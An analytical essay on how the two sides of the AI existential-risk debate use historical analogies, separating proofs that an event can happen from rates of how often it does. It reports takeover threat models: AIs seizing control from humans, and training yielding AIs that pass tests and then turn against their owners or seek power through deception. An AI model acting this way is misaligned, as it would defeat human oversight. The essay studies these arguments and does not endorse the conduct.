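# Possibility proofs and base rates: how the two sides of the AI risk debate use historical analogies

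## Two things a precedent can show: that an event can happen, and how often it does

People disagree about whether advanced AI will lead to a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. No such catastrophe has happened before, so much of the argument relies on historical analogies. Pessimists, who think a catastrophe is likely enough to dominate policy, often point to the Neanderthals and the other hominids that *Homo sapiens* displaced. Optimists, who think a catastrophe is very unlikely, often point to the many inventions that have not destroyed humanity. Many people hold parts of both positions.

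Scott Alexander sets the two arguments side by side in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone can count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the rate is about 0%. Someone else can count about a dozen times that a more intelligent hominid species wiped out and replaced a less intelligent one, and conclude that the rate is about 100%. Alexander treats both as counts, but a person can also cite the Neanderthals simply to show that a more capable species can displace a less capable one, which requires only one case.

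### The terms

An analogy compares two things by pointing out ways they seem alike. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an argument from analogy usually starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of the first, or a similar one, also belongs to the second. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin inferred that it would probably attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to find out.

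A possibility proof (some writers prefer "existence proof") is a real case offered to show that a kind of event can happen, with no claim about how often it does. For example, one cracked phone screen proves that phone screens can crack.

The remaining terms come from forecasting and can be illustrated with an invented example. Suppose a builder has fitted twenty kitchens and finished fifteen of them late. The base rate of lateness, the share of past cases with that outcome, is 75%. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of cases from which the rate is calculated. A new customer who knows nothing else might take 75% as a prior, the probability given to a claim before weighing evidence specific to the case, and lower it on learning that this kitchen needs no plumbing. Forecasting from the twenty earlier jobs is the outside view. Listing the steps of this particular job and adding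 up the days is the inside view, because it relies on a causal model of the case itself. The base rate would have been different if the customer had counted every kitchen in the city, and calculating both rates doesn't show which reference class to use.

### What each kind of argument needs

Whatever has happened must have been possible. Aristotle's *Poetics* makes this point in explaining why tragic poets kept to historic names. Audiences believe what they think is possible, he argues, and nobody can doubt that something was possible if it has already happened.

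The harder step is applying the old case to the new one. The disappearance of the Neanderthals proves that Neanderthals could disappear, but it is evidence about humans and AI only if the two situations are alike in the respects that matter. The philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, gives an example about horses. A buyer who knows that other horses of the same breed and size have jumped a 1.3-metre fence can conclude that the young stallion for sale could jump one too. But the similarity has to be relevant to the question. The fact that a mare of that breed and size has given birth, for example, is no evidence that the stallion could. When no similar case exists, as with the spread of a virus unlike any that scientists have tracked, past cases don't justify a belief either way. So an optimist who thinks AI resembles hominids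 in none of the relevant respects can accept that the Neanderthals disappeared and still reject the possibility proof.

Establishing a base rate, or how often an event happens, takes more work than showing that it can happen. It requires a set of cases collected without regard to how they turned out, and a reason for counting the new case among them. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if there is no evidence about whether a drug cures cancer, the sensible guess is that it doesn't, because most things don't. One successful drug barely changes that guess, and a long run of failures doesn't show that a cure is impossible. Both kinds of claim can be true of the same event, since people do win lotteries even though any given ticket is almost certain to lose.

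### The arithmetic

A simple formula shows how much a possibility proof can do:

P(catastrophe) = P(mechanism can work) × P(catastrophe, given that it can)

The mechanism here is the one pessimists fear, in which AI more capable than humans displaces them or permanently takes control from them. "Catastrophe" means extinction or permanent loss of control that comes about in this way. The risk of somebody using AI to build a weapon would need a separate calculation. Under this definition the equation holds exactly, because the catastrophe cannot happen unless the mechanism can work.

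A pure possibility proof affects only the first factor. It can raise that factor to at most 1, so it multiplies the total by at most 1/P(mechanism can work). Suppose three doubters all put the second factor at 0.1 and differ only on the first.

| Probability that the mechanism can work | Estimate of catastrophe before the proof | Estimate after it | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
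| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100 |

The doubter at 0.5 doubles the estimate, while the doubter at 0.9 raises it by only a ninth, a change hardly worth arguing for. All three end up at 0.10, the value of the second factor, so any remaining disagreement with a pessimist is about that factor.

Alexander reached a similar view without the algebra in a later post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that existence proofs can refute a claim of complete certainty, which few people make, but can otherwise make a doubter only slightly more humble. "Slightly" is right for the first row of the table but badly wrong for the last, because someone who had all but ruled the mechanism out should change their mind a great deal. His example of a useless precedent is a lottery winner, whose existence gives other ticket holders no reason to expect a win. They already know that tickets can win,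 so the first factor in the formula is already 1 for them and the precedent cannot raise it.

These multipliers are upper limits. A critic who finds the hominids only partly comparable to AI might go only from 0.5 to 0.7, which would multiply the estimate by 1.4.

The calculation also assumes that the precedent doesn't change the second factor, but in practice it may. Suppose the doubter at 0.5 hears that displacement followed in every one of a dozen cases, accepts that the mechanism can work, and also raises the second factor from 0.1 to 0.4. The estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.40, an eightfold increase. Proof of possibility accounts for a doubling, and the remaining factor of four comes from a belief about how often capable newcomers displace incumbents. That belief needs the same support as any base rate, including an argument for the reference class. This is true even if the second factor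 rose because someone cited a single species.

An optimist who takes a rate from the record of inventions is instead estimating the whole left-hand side of the formula at once. A hundred harmless inventions might mean that the mechanism cannot work, or that it can but seldom does, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

### Older versions of the distinction

Philosophers distinguished whether an event can happen from how often it does long before anyone applied either question to AI. William Dray's *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957) begins with a puzzle from a popular magazine. Radio listeners heard that a baseball fielder had caught a ball high up against a fence they knew to be twenty feet tall, and they could not see how. The fielder had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform at that height. This explanation removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, but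 leaves open why the fielder made the effort and whether such catches are common.

Dray called this explaining "how-possibly", as opposed to explaining "why-necessarily", which shows that an event had to happen. He insisted that a how-possibly explanation can fully answer its own question, and that anyone who then demands sufficient conditions has changed the question, though he allowed that it always makes sense to ask the further question. Both points apply to the AI risk debate. A pessimist who cites the Neanderthals to someone who thinks displacement is impossible may have said all that is needed. An optimist who then asks how likely displacement is has asked a different question, and is entitled to an answer.

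Dray's historians knew that their events had happened, whereas forecasters don't know whether theirs will. But the distinction doesn't depend on that knowledge. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) applies it to highly idealised models, separating claims about what could explain something from claims about what does.

One of Dray's own examples doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained the success of the English Revolution of 1688–89 by the accident of James II, who united Tories and Whigs against himself. A peaceful settlement had seemed improbable, and Trevelyan addressed that doubt by adding a fact that made it more likely. An argument has to address what the listener doubts, so proving that displacement is possible won't persuade someone who already thought it possible but unlikely.

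Bartha draws a similar distinction between two meanings of "plausible". On a probabilistic reading, a plausible claim has some degree of probability, and every relevant resemblance adds to it. John Stuart Mill thought of analogy this way. On what Bartha calls the modal reading, a plausible claim has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, which is not a matter of degree. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force inside itself. Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so Priestley suggested that electricity does too. The analogy showed which of many candidate laws was worth testing. Bartha argues that insisting on restating this conclusion as a probability distracts from the point of the argument.

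He recommends keeping the two readings apart because translating between them is difficult. This is a fair objection to the two-factor formula, which translates possibility into a number. The formula needs a starting value for the first factor, and someone who has never considered whether AI could displace humans may not have one. Bartha reports the philosopher Wesley Salmon's suggestion that analogies help to show that a new hypothesis is serious enough to receive a prior, which later evidence can then update. For someone without a starting value, the precedent supplies a starting point, and the multipliers in the table do not apply.

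Counting resemblances does not give a probability either. According to Bartha, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. In his example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. A pessimist who lists ten similarities between AI and early humans has therefore not yet given a reason for any particular estimate, and neither has an optimist who replies with ten differences. The listed features matter only if they have something to do with displacement.

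Climate scientists face a similar problem. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people have reliable probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know only what is possible. He argues that nobody can make reliable probabilistic forecasts of the global climate, so scientists need sound methods for justifying claims about what could happen, including the worst case. Betz later wrote that policymakers should consider every kind of possibility, including those that scientists have articulated but not verified. If he is right, a claim that something can happen may deserve consideration in a decision before anyone has estimated its probability.

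### The hypothesis

Perhaps the two sides of the AI debate talk past each other because one argues that a catastrophe can happen while the other argues about how often such events happen. Each side would then be saying something true that poorly answers the other's question.

A recent exchange seems to illustrate this distinction. In Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the parables are meant to show that a catastrophe is possible, a demand for evidence of how likely it is misses their purpose. But the book's title is a claim about what will happen, and no possibility proof can support that. So much of the complaint still stands even if the parables are only meant to show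 possibility.

Other evidence counts against the diagnosis. Alexander, a pessimist who on Astral Codex Ten put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, argued from frequency when he cited a dozen successor species. He plainly didn't take his own figure of 100% at face value, but used it to cancel the optimists' 0%. Optimists sometimes rely on a single case. The later Astral Codex Ten post attacks people who cite an old and supposedly needless fear of coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. Alexander admits there that he once liked an argument of much the same form from his own side, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard saw how to produce one.

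A rival explanation is that the two sides hold different beliefs about how technology changes over the long run. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) traced the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all to such beliefs. They set aside the question of harm, but if something similar holds for catastrophe, two people could agree on which question they were asking and still disagree just as much.

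The hypothesis can be tested against what people on each side say. If it is right, pessimists should rely little on how often displacement has occurred, optimists should mostly grant that the mechanism can work, and much of the disagreement should disappear once both sides separate whether displacement can happen from how often it does. Pessimists who argue from counts of species are evidence against the hypothesis, as are optimists who deny that the mechanism could work at all.

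## The case from displaced hominids and other precedents for losing control

Pessimists rely mainly on two precedents. One is the power that humans hold over other apes and perhaps once held over hominids that are now extinct. The other is human evolution, which they treat as a training process that produced creatures with goals of their own. Pessimists need both precedents because an AI would take control only if it had the ability to do so and a goal that control would serve.

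### The second species argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument from apes as a series of premises in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page on the wiki of a group that researches the future of AI:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are more cognitively capable. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it.
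2. So if another "species" with greater cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of what happens from then on, and most of what could have made the future worthwhile will be gone.
3. AI will become that species.

Better-known versions of the argument are more cautious. Stuart Russell called it the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and posed it as a question. AI Impacts quotes him asking "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used apes to answer people who expect to switch a dangerous AI off: "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine could do the same far better.

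Richard Ngo named the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He writes that if AIs become better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep control, and don't want to obey, then "humanity might become only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that artificial general intelligence would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He sums it up as the view that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a philosopher's term for an example that makes a conclusion feel natural.

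If the comparison with apes holds, it proves that a population can lose its position to a more capable one without anybody wishing it harm. Few people have anything against gorillas, but people clear forest for timber and farmland, and the gorillas' survival now depends largely on human decisions. Nate Soares described the same mechanism for AI on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, though, so they are a precedent for losing control and not for extinction. Pessimists need the Neanderthals and the other lost hominids as a precedent for extinction, and it isn't obvious that those died out because *Homo sapiens* was cleverer.

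The ape analogy also supports only part of the argument for catastrophe. In his full argument, Ngo defends four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. The analogy bears almost entirely on the last claim, of which Ngo was already fairly confident. He ranked it just behind the claim that people will build such AIs, and was least sure that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals.

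He gives no figures, but invented ones show how much a precedent could matter. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for all four together. A precedent so convincing that it made the last claim certain would raise the total to 0.8³, or about 51%. Most of the remaining doubt would concern what goals AIs will have, and the gorilla precedent gives no evidence about that.

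### Elephants, leopards and culture

Grace and her co-authors also list objections, one of which is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the same comparison, calls humans and chimpanzees a sample size of one and looks for other pairs. Chimpanzees, for example, are cleverer than the leopards that share their forests but have nothing like the power over them that humans have.

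Elephants and moths want different things, so they have little to fight over. Leopards are a harder case because they prey on chimpanzees, which are more intelligent. The best reply is that one species became good enough at planning, cooperating and making tools to dominate all the others, and AI companies are trying to build machines that surpass people at those things. A pessimist can argue this without claiming that cleverer animals usually win. On this view, leopards show that a modest gap in intelligence isn't enough. But they do refute a general law that greater intelligence brings dominance, and the AI Impacts version seems to need such a law because it says humans "will lose control".

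Grace also objects that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, but that gives it no power over people. Ngo's wording avoids this problem by referring to the tasks by which humans maintain and exert control, which presumably include strategy, science, persuasion and running large organisations. But this wording makes the argument less informative, because anything better than people at all those tasks will very likely be able to take control. The dispute is then about whether AI will reach that point.

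A deeper objection is that humans may dominate other species much more because they can store what they learn and pass it on than because their individual brains are powerful. Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates the size of this effect in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection acts once. Even if only one part in ten thousand of what each generation learns is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Critics pointed out that many animals also pass on information outside their genes, for example by imitation. Pope replied that those channels were already roughly full, so they could not produce the same runaway accumulation.

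The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, also traces human power to cumulative culture, and finds this somewhat reassuring. He argues that groups deliberate better when their members think differently, so AIs would have a reason to value human flourishing and the different perspective that people bring. But AIs could keep some people around and thinking for this reason without giving them any control. The reason is also weaker if AIs can differ enough from one another in how they think.

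Pessimists can accept that culture matters most and still keep their argument. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it starts with much of the culture that took humans millennia to build. Developers can also copy a trained model at will, while every human child has to learn from scratch. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter a great deal as AI goes from human-level ability to superintelligence.

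### Precedents from human history

If culture and organisation matter more than brains, conquests may be better precedents than apes, because both sides in a conquest had the same kind of brain. The economist James Miller, with extensive help from an AI, has compiled a long catalogue of precedents that pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with past events. Under takeover, he includes Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards and broke up a command structure that had held millions of people together. He also includes the East India Company, a trading firm that ended up taxing and governing much of India. Under power-seeking, he lists revolutionary movements that had very different ideals but all hurried to secure the army and the newspapers. He also lists cancer, because a tumour draws the body's blood supply towards itself and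 evades the immune system without intending to.

Miller presents the catalogue as evidence that worries about superintelligence follow patterns already seen in the world, and it does show that. Pizarro's conquest alone proves that a small group with better weapons and coordination can take over a large society, and the example doesn't depend on any theory about intelligence in apes. Miller sometimes claims more, as when he writes that in history the stronger party often dictates what happens next.

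Miller's catalogue can't support the claim that the stronger party "often" wins, because he chose the cases for how they turned out. His entry on the European partition of Africa doesn't mention Ethiopia, whose army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Adding a hundred more successful conquests wouldn't help. The conquerors also had other advantages. Miller notes that disease had weakened the Inca population and that a civil war had divided it. The conquerors also arrived wanting land and gold, so their example leaves open what an AI would want.

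### Whether a newcomer would want control

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the role of motives explicit in a 2017 blog post quoted by AI Impacts. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. An AI with no interest in dominance would not meet the first of these conditions. Ngo grants that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence, and worries that his own account of AI goals may be too anthropomorphic. Another difference, which Carlsmith mentions when he compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth, is that people get to build the aliens.

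One answer is that competition will give AIs the wrong motives whatever their builders intend. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that rivalry among companies and militaries will select for AIs that deceive and gain power. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by developers is more like domestication. People bred dogs from wolves by favouring docile animals, and developers can likewise favour obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

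Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) describes how supervision might lapse. In its example, AI runs two states in which people no longer do any economically important work. One state prioritizes its citizens' comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. Over time the second state becomes more powerful and may absorb the first, although nobody set out to breed AIs that neglect people. The article also offers a more hopeful precedent for survival, though hardly one for staying in control. Bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, and some found new places to live inside them.

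### Evolution as a case of training gone astray

The other stock precedent is directly about motives. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, a standard biologists call inclusive genetic fitness because it includes copies passed on through relatives. Yet humans came to want food, sex, friendship and many other things, and many chose to have sex without having children once they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example as early as 2007 in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined creatures who cared only about fitness. They would never use birth control, and they would refuse sweets as soon as sweets threatened their survival.

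To apply this to AI, pessimists compare natural selection to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI systems. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time to improve its score on a measure called the loss function. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, sets out the resulting argument in three steps:

1. Evolution is analogous to a loss function.
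2. Humans do not want to minimise that loss.
3. Therefore AIs will not want to minimise whichever loss function trains them.

The essay objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, but concedes that the argument can work if readers imagine a goal for evolution.

A single case can support the claim that a process which selects only for results may produce a general intelligence that wants something else, but it can't support the stronger "will not" in the third step. The weaker claim is worth proving to anyone who assumes that an AI trained to be helpful must end up wanting to help.

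Pope argues that evolution offers no evidence even for this. Pessimists often say that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment, and that humans began to behave differently in the modern one, which corresponds to deployment. They fear that an AI will likewise behave well while developers are testing it and badly once they release it. But Pope points out that people keep learning throughout their lives. People who grow up today learn from a world with ice cream and contraception, which people 50,000 years ago did not have. He calls these two upbringings different "training runs". A developer who trained two fresh copies of a system on different data would expect them to behave differently, and would learn nothing from this about how either copy behaves after release.

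Pope's broader complaint is that evolution shaped genes, which built a brain that then did billions of steps of learning evolution didn't supervise, whereas gradient descent adjusts the AI itself. Pope argues that one process can teach us little about another, just as other car makers have nothing to learn from EVO-Inc., an imaginary car maker whose cars explode because the space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps.

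The point about training runs refutes the story about deployment, but not the simpler claim that selection produced creatures with goals other than fitness. Ancestral humans weren't trying to maximise their fitness either, so there was a gap between what evolution selected for and what people wanted even within a single run. Pope calls this gap near-total and says it was an easily predicted consequence of evolution's two levels. Both sides therefore accept the simpler claim, but disagree about whether AI training is similar enough to evolution for the same thing to happen.

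Part of that disagreement is about the human mind. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong how closely the two processes correspond. The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within each lifetime. That supports Pope's view. Byrnes added that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. If genes specify much of what people want, evolution looks more like gradient descent.

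Pope also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how minds develop. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he notes that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. AI systems encounter human values throughout their training data. The difference is real and favours the optimists, though a system can understand what people value without sharing those values.

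Zvi Mowshowitz attacks Pope's standard of evidence in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Pope holds that if we understand the mechanism behind a past event, and AI development lacks it, we should stop citing the event. Mowshowitz answers that this would exclude nearly every argument from a reference class, and that he doesn't see sceptics applying the rule to their own arguments. He has a point. We know roughly why bicycles and telephones didn't kill everyone, and those reasons don't carry over to AI, so by Pope's rule an optimist couldn't cite them. Mowshowitz also thinks we could learn something useful from Pope's hypothetical company that fitted landmines as hubcaps and still came to dominate the car market. Pope replied that he had invented the company to illustrate two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes.

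AI training has also changed since Pope wrote in 2023. Developers now reward models for the results of long stretches of written reasoning, so more happens between adjustments. Training therefore resembles evolution's two levels a little more closely, but there are still far fewer than a billion unsupervised steps between adjustments, and the adjustments still act on the model itself.

Others keep the comparison with evolution but dispute its lesson. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges evolution by the size of the human population, and at about eight billion people, evolution has done very well by that measure. But birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, so the success may not last. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests replacing natural selection with a breeder who has a particular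 task in mind. Breeders usually get the trait they select for, but they have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, so even this more reassuring precedent shows that selection can have unintended results, if milder ones.

### What pessimists use the cases to prove

Some pessimists claim only that disaster is possible. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* explicitly makes no claim about likelihood and calls debates over exact probabilities distracting. Without appealing to apes or evolution, it argues that AI will probably change life faster than anything since the dawn of our species, that such change is hard to steer, and that the outcome could therefore be very bad for people. Carlsmith's intuition pump is similarly modest, and he refers readers elsewhere for a more rigorous case.

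Ngo thinks there is "a significant chance" that all four of his claims will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He uses humans as the best available example of general intelligence but admits that the analogy is imperfect. He also wants more than a bare possibility of catastrophe, and warns against arguing that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the probability is much less than 1%.

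In his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky writes that optimising a system for a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal. He says this is what happened in the only case we know about, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect it again. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional pessimist called Doomimir also appeals to "our only example", and says that the differences between gradient descent and natural selection don't affect the lesson.

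Evolution provides a sample of only one for estimating a base rate. Suppose someone starts out believing that every rate of failure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. They would give the next case a 1/2 chance of going wrong before hearing about evolution, and a 2/3 chance afterward. Most of the final figure comes from the starting assumption, so Yudkowsky's argument has to rest mainly on its theoretical reasons.

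Readers can easily miss the shift from one claim to the other. In a comment on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, the post's author accepts a weaker form of the argument from evolution but distinguishes it from a stronger one that many formulations imply.

Yudkowsky and Soares make both kinds of claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Part II tells a story in which an AI causes human extinction. Their online *Resources for Part II* says that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go in many other ways. The story is a how-possibly explanation in Dray's sense, meant to help readers imagine how extinction could come about. Their main thesis is much stronger. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) states it as the claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Soares was just as firm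 on Clearer Thinking, where he told the host that "might kill us" was too weak a summary.

Evolution helps support that stronger thesis. It appears in the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes it as Yudkowsky and Soares's primary argument that training by gradient descent won't produce the goals developers want. Mechanize's complaint about parables is partly aimed at this kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares do address the differences, and their *Resources for Chapter 4* page lists, among the questions the chapter covers, how gradient descent differs from natural selection and what that implies for what AIs will want. But to argue from one case to a default outcome, they need to show that gradient descent shares whatever led evolution to produce creatures with other goals, and Pope's argument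 about the two levels directly challenges that step.

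## The case from past technologies and past false alarms

Optimists have many more cases to draw on than pessimists. People have invented things for thousands of years and often feared the results, yet humanity has survived every invention, and most people live far better than their ancestors did. An AI catastrophe would be unlike nearly all of that experience, so optimists think anyone who predicts one needs unusually good evidence.

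They support this view with statistics about extinction, alarms, and the speed and spread of economic change, and they often shift from one kind to another.

| What it measures | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| How often inventions destroy humanity | Inventions that led to extinction or permanent loss of control | All major inventions |
| How often alarms are false | Public alarms about inventions that proved unfounded | All public alarms about inventions, true or false |
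| How fast economic transitions happen | Years the transition took | Years the economy took to double beforehand |
| How local economic transitions are | First movers' share of the population afterwards | Their share beforehand |

The first numerator is zero, but how much that rules out depends partly on how many of the inventions could have destroyed humanity. The second statistic mostly concerns smaller harms. The investor Sarah Guo conflated the two when she told a conference panel that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, but that false alarm was not a prediction of extinction.

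### Hanson's growth transitions

The most developed version of the optimists' case uses statistics on economic transitions. In *AI risk, again*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) doubts a scenario in which a small AI venture stumbles on one extremely potent innovation and grows from a tiny part of the world economy into something more powerful than everyone else combined. For this to end in disaster, the venture must keep rivals from using the innovation. Its system must be smarter than people at nearly everything, coordinate its own enormous operations, have its own plans and goals, and turn against its owners' aims after passing their tests.

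Hanson calls this "a logically possible scenario, not excluded by what we know", but he is disappointed that so many people find it likely, "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience". A possibility proof would not change his view, because he already accepts that the scenario is possible.

The experience he has in mind is mainly the history of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson took estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. He looked for a small number of steady growth rates that would fit all 54 data points, and joined each old way of growing to the new one with this formula:

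C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new economies, each growing exponentially, and *a* sets how abruptly the new one takes over. If *a* is 1, the total is their sum. If *a* is very large, the total equals whichever output is bigger, so the switch is instant. The best fit put *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a fairly sharp change, and at 0.094 for industry, a very gradual one.

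| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The three transitions are the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The economy currently doubles about every 15 years rather than every 6.3 because, in this model, the change to industry is still under way. Another speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to a week or two. Hanson's 2023 forecast is milder, with the economy doubling every few months or faster, and he thinks AI is the most likely cause.

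Hanson's estimate of the warning time seems to come from a pattern he described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The switches to farming and to industry each took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Farming took over within a few millennia, when the doubling time was nearly a quarter of a million years, and industry within a few centuries, when it was about 900 years. With a doubling time of 15 years, the next switch should take less time than that, and in 2023 he put it at roughly a decade. He thinks that is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal any AI systems that are not doing what their owners want.

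A decade is near the long end of what Hanson's series supports, and the same regularity allows a much faster transition. If "a few centuries" means 300 years, the shift to industry took about a third of the previous doubling time. A third of today's 15-year doubling time is five years. If "a few millennia" means 3,000 years, the shift to farming took just over 1% of the previous doubling time, which today would be less than three months. Hanson wrote in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that the next transition would take "a few years at most".

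The warning period matters because Hanson wants to leave most of the work on AI risk until then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later. In 2023 he added that nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for controlling twentieth-century weapons, and that the new chatbots were very unlike the self-improving agents pessimists fear. That last point is much less convincing now. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories include the chief scientists of several leading AI companies. The signatories write that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn that progress may happen too fast for anyone to control the resulting systems. If control research is best done on real systems, as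 Hanson argues, the case for waiting is weaker than it was.

### How far to trust the series

The data are thin. Hanson relied on two population estimates, drawn largely from genetic evidence, for the whole period before 10,000 BC. One contributor to the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a paper modelling long-run growth, called the data so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than verbal debate. The contributor also pointed out that modellers can claim any curve fits if they don't specify how the errors behave. In his abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and faster growth mode within a century.

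In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that past growth depended on human brains running at a fixed speed, so extrapolating it past the arrival of much faster minds ignores a change in the underlying cause. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* likewise asks for a rule on when such trends apply. Hanson gave a chance of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yet Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose that could happen only if the series broke. If the chance of a break is 1/4, his estimate implies a chance of less than 4% that such a rise would follow a break. If the chance of a break is 1/2, it implies less than 2%. So Hanson must think such a rise very unlikely even if the series breaks, and the series can't be his reason for thinking so.

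Hanson's other reason is that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, so no small group gets far ahead on its own. For example, Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the computer mouse, led a team whose tools might have been expected to make it ever better at building tools. Instead, most of its money dried up in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's claim about innovation is causal and doesn't depend on the growth series, and evidence about how AI research is done can support or undermine it.

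### The first transition and the other hominids

Hanson also writes in his 2023 post that the gains from each transition spread widely, with large parts of the world growing together, "not one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest".

That fits farming and industry. In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson estimated that after farming arrived in Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the population and earlier locals the rest. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and he doubted that the Western Europeans of 1500 account for more than half of the descendants alive today. He concluded that they had multiplied their share by less than 2.5, though growing from 18% to 50% would multiply it by about 2.8.

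The arrival of humans went differently. According to the same post, when successive waves of people left Africa, later waves "almost completely displaced earlier waves". The other hominids are extinct, though some of their genes survive. The first of Hanson's three transitions is therefore a precedent for the pessimists' view. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2008 debate when he asked what separated Engelbart's team from two earlier "world takeovers", neither of which was farming or industry. Hanson referred him to his own work on inequality between early and late adopters.

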